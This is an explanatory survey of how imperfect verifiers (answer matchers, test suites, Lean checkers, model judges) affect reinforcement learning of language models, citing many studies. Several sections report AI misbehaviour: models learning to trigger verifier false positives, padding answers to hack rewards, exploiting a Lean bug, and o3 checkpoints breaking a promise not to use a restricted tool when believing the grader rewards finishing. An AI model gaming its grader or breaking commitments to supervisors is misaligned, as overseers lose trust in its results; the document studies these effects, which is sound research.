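Both examples come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested three widely used matching programs on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 0.98 in every test. The table gives recall, the share of right answers that each program accepted. Skywork-OR1 contains harder mathematics than MATH, and WebInstruct-Verified includes subjects such as physics and finance.

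| Matching program | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Outside mathematics, a matching program may reject about half or more of the right answers. One remedy is to have a small language model recheck the answers the program rejects. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised recall on the mathematics collections by about three points, while average precision stayed at about 98%.

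Many of the rejections have little to do with mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of the four were settings of the same Hugging Face library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of reference and rewritten answers. With the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, whereas earlier reports had blamed the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. Models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the rates do not predict how many real responses a verifier would reject.

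Xin also found a false positive that depends on the size of the reference answer. One verifier accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, to allow for rounding, so 10,001 passes when the reference is 10,000. The verifier rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. This matters for counting problems, where an answer that is off by one is wrong.

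### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Developers usually verify a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrong program that passed every test for its task in HumanEval, a collection of 164 small programming tasks. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program built the sorted list correctly, but its last line converted the list to a set, which could lose the sorted order because Python sets have no guaranteed order.

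The original tests did not expose the mistake. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the program correctly returns [2, 3]. The standard version of Python stores small whole numbers in a small set according to their remainder after division by 8, so numbers below 8 happen to come out in ascending order. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the correct output is [1, 6, 8], but 8 has remainder 0, so the program returns [8, 1, 6].

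HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per task on average. Liu and colleagues raised the average to 764 by asking ChatGPT for difficult inputs, altering those inputs automatically, and comparing each program's output with that of a reference solution. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on the expanded set. Some of the reference solutions were also wrong.

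Tests for large software projects have similar gaps. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and the project's code, then grades the model's change, or patch, with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) finds that some of these tests never run the code that the patch affects, while others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of the first weakness from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests check the output of a function called *escape()* but never run *urlize()*, which processes web addresses and depends on that output. A patch that fixes *escape()* but neglects *urlize()* passes every test.

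Estimates of how often incorrect patches pass the tests vary widely, partly because they count different things. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches by a GPT-4 system, of which 12.75% passed the tests but were incorrect. It also cites a study of three later systems, in which 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect. The highest figure, 32% of passing patches, comes from *SWE-Proof*. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of 500 tasks, but the share fell to 58.2% after language models looked for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. Because this audit used the developers' fix as the standard, it may have failed some patches that differ from it in ways the bug report leaves open.

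### Correct programs that fail their tests

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the *SWE-ABS* team inspected its own new tests and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. After the team removed or revised those tests, the stronger test suites still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%.

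The developers' original tests are often too strict as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one implementation. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations, and its tests import a function named *get_annotation*. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
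- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description did not request. One description covers a single bug in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The audit selected tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole collection. But even if every unaudited task were sound, about 16% of the 500 tasks would be flawed.

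An overly strict test can reward memory. One task requires an *edit_only* parameter, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling from the release notes that Django 4.1 added a parameter with that name. A model that wrote an equally good fix without having seen the release notes would probably have failed.

OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the collection's tasks are broken because their tests are too strict or too lax, or their descriptions are incomplete or misleading. The best models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

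Chen and colleagues found that tests written by language models are also often too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tests that a model wrote to repair weak test suites, in which 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean gives far stronger guarantees than a test suite. Its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that the formal statement holds in every case it covers, but that statement may still differ from the intended problem.

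One problem in ProverBench, a collection for testing automated provers, has two variables swapped. It concerns the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the equation simplifies to u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the problem gives the formula as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1, the correct formula gives u = 2, x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides of the original equation equal 16. The problem's formula gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, and the two sides are 28 and 40. The Lean version repeats the mistake and also omits the definition of u, so no prover can prove the statement.

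*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits this collection and four others. Several hazards come from Lean's conventions, which assign a value to every operation. In Lean, 2 divided by 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 if both are natural numbers. A statement that relies on ordinary arithmetic can therefore change its meaning without causing an error. Other statements omit part of the task, such as finding when an inequality becomes an equality, or contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved.

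Automatic checks of 13 versions of the five collections produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate of a defect. These counts are not error rates, because many versions overlap, a warning may be harmless, and half of the certified defects are improper uses of axioms in ProverBench alone.

Defects in a benchmark's statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In the group's tests on ProofNet, provers scored lower on the corrected version than on the original, which contained statements that were too weak.

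A prover can also succeed by exploiting a weakness in the formal statement or in the software. The AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of one of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than he had intended, which nobody had noticed until then. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear complete although the kernel had never checked it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

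Experts can closely check the formal statement of one famous conjecture, but a training set may contain many thousands of statements. Language models can help pick out the suspicious ones. On 92 problems, many with known errors, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people still had to review them.

The quality of the formal statement also matters for software. In *SWE-Proof*, a correct formal specification raised the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests from 85.0% to 95.1% on average, partly because the specification identified which functions to change. Performance did not improve when the model wrote its own specification and verified its code against it.

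### Language models as judges

A language model can judge responses for which nobody has written a matching rule or a test. Some judges compare the response with a reference answer, while others see only the question and the response. Many judges accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A matching program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Another model in their survey was stricter than the first judge, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

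A judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and still approve responses that contain no solution. Gupta and Joshi report that four well-known models had average false positive rates between 6.0% and 80.6% on such responses in one study. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found this weakness in every judge they tested that writes out its reasoning, including judges trained specifically for verification. Judges trained to give a verdict directly were much harder to deceive.

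Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

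The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and chose many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the overlap in the judges' errors is not limited to such items. On a separate task, choosing the better of two responses, the judges were together worth only 2.0 independent votes.

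### Verifying stronger models

A verifier can become less reliable when it checks a better model's answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that answer matching had an average recall of 0.92 on responses from two reasoning models and higher recall on responses from weaker models. The stronger models solve more problems with complicated answers, which the matching rules fail to recognise.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 15 models judged one another's responses without reference answers. Stronger models made mistakes that were harder to detect. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong responses that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model being judged became stronger.

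Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right answers from both a weak model and a strong one. The weak model is right 40% of the time, and the judge rejects 68% of its wrong answers. Of 100 answers, the judge accepts 36 right ones and about 19 wrong ones, so filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 65%. The strong model is right 80% of the time, but the judge rejects only 17% of its wrong answers. Of 100 answers, the judge accepts 72 right ones and about 17 wrong ones, so filtering raises accuracy only from 80% to 81%.

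The difficulty of the problem has a separate effect. The survey reports that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This matters because developers most need a verifier to recognise correct solutions to hard problems.

A stronger judge helps in some cases. Zhou and colleagues found that models which solve more problems are generally better judges, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. When judging responses from a strong model, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters.

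Nearly all of these measurements use a fixed collection of responses, but in reinforcement learning the responses change during training, partly because of the verifier's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi suspect that measurements on fixed collections understate how often a model in training produces false positives it can exploit, but nobody has measured this directly.

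## Training against a verifier that makes mistakes

The kind of errors a verifier makes affects training more than how often it makes them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if that probability also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as the format or a particular word. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

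### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the false positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, the false negative rate. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If the model is right with probability s, the average reward over all its answers is a + Js. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, leaves an average of J(1 − s) for a correct answer and −Js for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − s and −s, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J, which statisticians call Youden's index.

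With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, J is 0.5. Correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7, and wrong answers receive 0.2. If the model is right half the time, the average reward is 0.45, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.25, instead of +0.5 and −0.5 with a perfect verifier.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze this effect in GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. This estimate is right for a problem the model solves half the time. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, the verifier's errors also raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.43, so the signal falls to about a third of what it would be without errors, and learning takes nearly three times as long.

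The theory predicts that when J is above zero, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier. When J is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and the model drifts without improving. When J is below zero, wrong answers receive more reward, and training makes them more common until the model is always wrong. With a KL penalty, the theory instead predicts that the model settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on J, and that further training does not improve it.

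### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and changing the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
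| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted, but the runs were too short to test whether models trained against the noisy verifiers would eventually catch up with those trained against the perfect one.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. A possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a smaller standard deviation gives a stronger signal. At a success rate of 13%, the standard deviation is 0.19 if the verifier makes only false negatives and 0.44 if it makes only false positives. The order reverses once the model solves most problems, so by this reasoning the late-training success rates that Rad and colleagues cite in support of the result would make false negatives more harmful.

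Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, they selected each group of responses with probability p and inverted all of its test results, which makes J equal to 1 − 2p. Without noise, the model's average score late in training was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. The score stayed within one percentage point of that at noise levels from 5% to 20%, and was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. At 40%, the share of problems solved in one attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% without noise.

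Later papers cite this study for the claim that RLVR tolerates 15% noise, but according to the current version, its estimates do not establish a general threshold. At 20% noise, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The way the errors are grouped also matters. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.891 when they inverted the rewards for whole groups and 0.864 when they inverted them for individual responses, compared with 0.900 without noise. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong. Inverting the whole group's rewards leaves them equal, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. Inverting just one makes a wrong answer the only one rewarded, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65.

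J does not explain every result. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that inverted the rewards for a share of the questions. With 40% inverted, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues added mistakes of their choice to a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps and measured its true accuracy with one attempt per problem.

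| Verifier's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
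| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models started at 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors mostly slowed them down, and they soon learned to avoid the formatting mark. Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every response was rewarded by about step 50, so the learning signal vanished and accuracy stopped rising.

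The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. But to include "python", the models wrote code and made up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that was almost always wrong.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how often the model already used it and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. Rewarding a common phrase associated with wrong answers caused collapse. With one such phrase, which initially appeared in 12.8% of responses, final accuracy was 2%. Rewarding a common phrase associated with correct answers led to a plateau. With one that initially appeared in 12.1% of responses, final accuracy was 68%. Rare phrases associated with wrong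 answers disappeared and did little harm.

A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the trained models were less accurate, probably because the rewards taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

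By contrast, models can recover from a very high rate of false negatives. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to confuse the program that detected the language. Accuracy then improved in both cases, after a long delay.

With a perfect verifier on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, most models kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

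### Leaky tests in practice

Egashira and colleagues designed the errors they studied, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in the tests for MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and they consistently accept certain wrong programs. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main predictions and analysis before collecting the data.

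Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and a stricter set of about a hundred tests per problem in five others. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 points more accurate. The 95% upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

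Some of the inflated reward came from programs that were actually wrong. An audit of all 2,821 responses that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of quirks in the stricter tests. The base model already made the same errors, and they did not become more common during training. Sampling 16 programs per problem before training was enough to predict fairly well on which problems wrong programs would earn reward.

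Two other small model families gave broadly similar results. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

### Measuring the damage exactly

In most tasks, nobody can compute the true quality of every response during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can. To explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, the model cites the features that mattered, such as the user's role or the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can find every minimal set of features that guarantees a given decision. The true score rises when the model cites features that matter and falls when it cites others.

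One flawed verifier checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision. A set that guarantees the decision still does so after irrelevant features are added, so the verifier cannot detect padding. If three features matter and the model cites those three and five others, the verifier gives the answer full score, but the answer's F1 is only 0.55.

Training against this verifier for 150 steps produced a clear case of reward hacking, in which the reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. The verifier's score reached 0.940 on new rules, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The table compares several verifiers. Selection error, measured before training, is the probability that a verifier selects the worse of two explanations. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

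| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Does not penalize irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

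The verifier that checked only the decision failed in a different way. The model almost always stated the decision correctly, so in 137 of the 150 steps all its responses earned the same reward and it learned nothing. A verifier that used a language model to read the explanations did no measurable harm, because it ranked them almost the same way as the exact verifier.

Arunkumar and colleagues also found that verifiers that overestimated quality did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underestimated it, for the same amount of misranking that reached the model. Overestimating was still worse when they repeated the experiments with other software and models, but the size of the difference remained very uncertain. The sufficiency check also did much less damage in the repeated experiments, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain why.

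### Why the results differ

A false positive is most dangerous when the model already produces the behaviour that triggers it and the same behaviour works on many problems. Padding an explanation or using a favoured word meets both conditions. The errors in Zhang's study probably did little harm because they had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so rewarding one of them taught the model no general trick.

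Verifiers used in practice can have general weaknesses too. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a model's outputs became one stock phrase that a language-model judge accepted. Earlier training can make such weaknesses easier for a model to find. In another study, six models first learned from a set of examples in which only 1.2% contained reward hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

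Errors tied to particular questions can reduce accuracy even when the model has no trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A developer therefore needs to know how many answers a verifier gets wrong, which ones they are, and whether the model can learn to produce them.

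### What the training data cannot reveal

A model's reward can rise while its accuracy falls. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. If it accepts 50% of the model's responses and 30% of those are wrong, the model is right 35% of the time. If acceptance later rises to 80% but 60% of the accepted responses are wrong, the model is right only 32% of the time.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the data seen in training cannot in general reveal whether the responses a verifier accepts are correct. Two situations can have the same model, verifier and verdicts, even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients then follow the same distribution in both, so any monitor that uses only these records must raise the alarm equally often in both.

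Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not tell us which ones. Moya and colleagues also show that no adjustment based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct responses. The record would be the same if the correct responses were the errors and the accepted errors were correct, so an adjustment that removes errors in one case would remove correct responses in the other.

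The proofs allow for every possible division of the accepted responses into right and wrong. A programmer who reads the code can rule out many of these divisions, and so can a stricter set of tests. Both do this by adding information about correctness that the original verdicts do not contain, as the theorem requires.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose to obtain that information by auditing some of the accepted responses, which means having a reliable person or system check whether they are actually correct. Training the model to make the errors found less likely may also make correct responses less likely, because the same parameters produce both.

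Their correction avoids this by leaving the acceptance rate alone. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of the audited errors. The training update becomes

g − λ [h − (h · g / ‖g‖²) g]

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The term in brackets is h with the part that points along g removed, so subtracting it does not change how fast acceptance rises at that moment. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so any reduction in the errors is matched by an equal gain in correct responses. Suppose a step would raise acceptance by 3 points, made up of 1 point of correct responses and 2 points of errors. If the correction makes errors fall by 1 point instead, correct responses must rise by 4.

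The guarantee assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response, that the audits cover every error the model produces and the verifier accepts, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for those errors. It also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

The correction nevertheless worked in a small test with incomplete audits. Moya and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a misleading hint that would pass this check. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. This is evidence that the method can work,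 but the researchers designed the task to encourage wrong answers that pass the check, and responses were easy to audit, so the test doesn't show that the method is practical for long programs or proofs.

### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn to aim for a favourable verdict from the verifier. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, presents a way to measure this tendency. The paper defines reward-seeking as basing one's behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores or monitors the model. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model can exploit a faulty test out of habit, without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns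 the reward.

A reward-seeking model and one that shares the developers' aims may behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers change what the model believes. They train one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is. Stating the preference in a prompt would be less reliable because the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test.

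*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The paper reports how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
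|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models also sided increasingly with the grader against users and developers on questions of coding style, although the strength of the trend varied. Their preferences between other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient to authority in general.

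To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had deliberately trained to reward-hack. On one coding-style feature, the difference was 86 points for that version and 33 points for the unmodified model.

The o3 versions tested had no safety training, so the results do not describe the released model. But they suggest that correcting a verifier's mistakes is not enough to prevent reward-seeking. When the verifier is right, a model that aims for its approval still earns full reward, so training does not discourage that aim. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing for reward-seeking during training as well as after a model's release.

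## Rewards for text that no program can check

Answer matching, test suites and proof checkers cover only a small part of what people write. An essay or a research plan has no answer key, so reinforcement learning on such text needs another source of reward. Some methods reward a model for predicting existing text. Others have a model grade the output against a checklist, use the probability of a reference answer as the reward, or reward agreement among samples from the model being trained.

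### Reasoning before the next token

In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced, the model reads the beginning of an ordinary text, writes out its reasoning and predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares eight attempts at each position.

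The experiments started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that had already learned to reason, and used 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so the training program skipped positions where a smaller model was nearly certain of the next token. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 23.8% on the hardest group of tokens and 45.1% on the easiest, compared with 20.4% and 41.6% when the original model predicted them without reasoning first. When the original model had to reason first, it was right at most 3.3% of the time, so much of the training went into learning how to predict tokens after reasoning.

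RPT also seemed to prepare the model for RLVR. On 200 mathematics problems, the original model scored 52.7% after RLVR and the RPT model scored 58.3%. A third model, which had continued ordinary next-token training on the same solutions, scored only 13.0%. It is a weak baseline because the extra training had cut its accuracy from 51.2% to 10.7% before RLVR, perhaps by replacing its long reasoning with the terse style of published solutions. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts RPT to models that process each token in several passes. In that study, continued next-token training left scores on general benchmarks flat, so RPT's gains did not come from seeing the text again.

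Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) retested RPT while developing a rival method in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*. They confirmed that the RPT model predicts tokens better than the original model, but did not confirm that RPT prepares a model better for RLVR. After RLVR, the RPT model scored 48.5% on 600 problems and the original model scored 51.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,000 in the first test, which may also have affected the result.

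Tian and colleagues found that RPT's responses averaged 872 tokens. With eight attempts, RPT generates about 7,000 tokens to learn from a single token of text, whereas ordinary training learns from every token in one pass. Their method shortens the reasoning to about 190 tokens and applies log-loss to all the tokens that reinforcement learning skips. Without the log-loss, the method's average accuracy at predicting tokens fell from 46.9% to 33.8%.

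### Matching the meaning of the next sentence

An exact match is a harsh standard for anything longer than a word or two. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, or RLPT, have the model predict a whole sentence, and a second model judges whether the prediction means the same as the real text. In half of the design, the model sees only what came before. In the other half, it fills a gap and also sees the sentence after it. The objective is

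average reward for continuing + λ · average reward for filling gaps

where each reward is 1 or 0 and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second task.

At first, the judge accepted a prediction only if its content matched that of the next sentence alone. Models often predicted two or three sentences correctly and received no reward, because one sentence may contain a single formula and another a whole argument. The final version accepts any prediction that matches the beginning of the following passage, and it gave better results in mathematics.

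Li and colleagues used RLPT to train three base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, after briefly fine-tuning them on instructions. The accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They did not compare RLPT with next-token training on the same text with the same amount of compute, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of additional training. The training data also included selected mathematics questions with answers, which makes the gains in mathematics harder to attribute to predicting ordinary text.

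### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, do without a match of any kind. The model writes a thought c before the next token x, and the reward is the resulting change in the token's log-probability:

reward = log q(x | context, c) − log q̄(x | context)

Here q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the next token without a thought. If a thought raises the probability of the real next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is log(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.69. Every thought therefore gets a graded reward, whereas RPT gives no signal when all eight guesses are wrong.

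Averaged over the data, this reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces log-loss. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in the thought and includes no separate next-token loss.

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B. RLP on 170 million tokens of text raised the model's average on mathematics and science benchmarks from 34.2% to 43.4%. Continued next-token training on the same tokens gave 35.0%. To match the computation RLP used to generate thoughts, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a model with next-token prediction on 6 billion tokens, about 35 times as much text, and it reached 38.0%. This comparison is the best evidence for any of the three methods because it controls for computation.

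RLP applied its reward to one randomly chosen token per document, with 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. Shorter thoughts gave much worse results. With a limit of 64 tokens, the trained model scored 11.5%, far below the untrained one.

With equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT averaged 35.7%. The gap was less than two points when both methods used the same amount of text, although RPT learned from many more positions in that case. RLP's developers ran the comparison on a small base model, whereas RPT was designed around a model that could already reason.

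RLP also improved larger models. The average for Qwen3-14B rose from 60.7% to 65.0%, and the average for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model rose from 42.8% to 61.3% after only 250 million tokens. The Nemotron model is unlikely to have learned much science from so little text. More probably, it learned to answer questions using knowledge it already had, a skill that later training would have taught it anyway.

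The table supports this reading. It gives each method's lead over its baseline, in percentage points, before and after both models received the same later training.

| Method and model | Test | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, 14 billion parameters | 200 mathematics problems | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| RPT, retested by Tian and colleagues | 600 mathematics problems | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| RLPT, 4 billion | AIME 2024 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
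| RLP, 1.7 billion | Average of mathematics and science tests | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| RLP, 12 billion | Average of mathematics and science tests | 18.5 | 2.8 |

The RLP models stay ahead after later training, but by much less than before, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains "compound." On one of the science averages, the 12-billion-parameter RLP model ends up two points behind its baseline.

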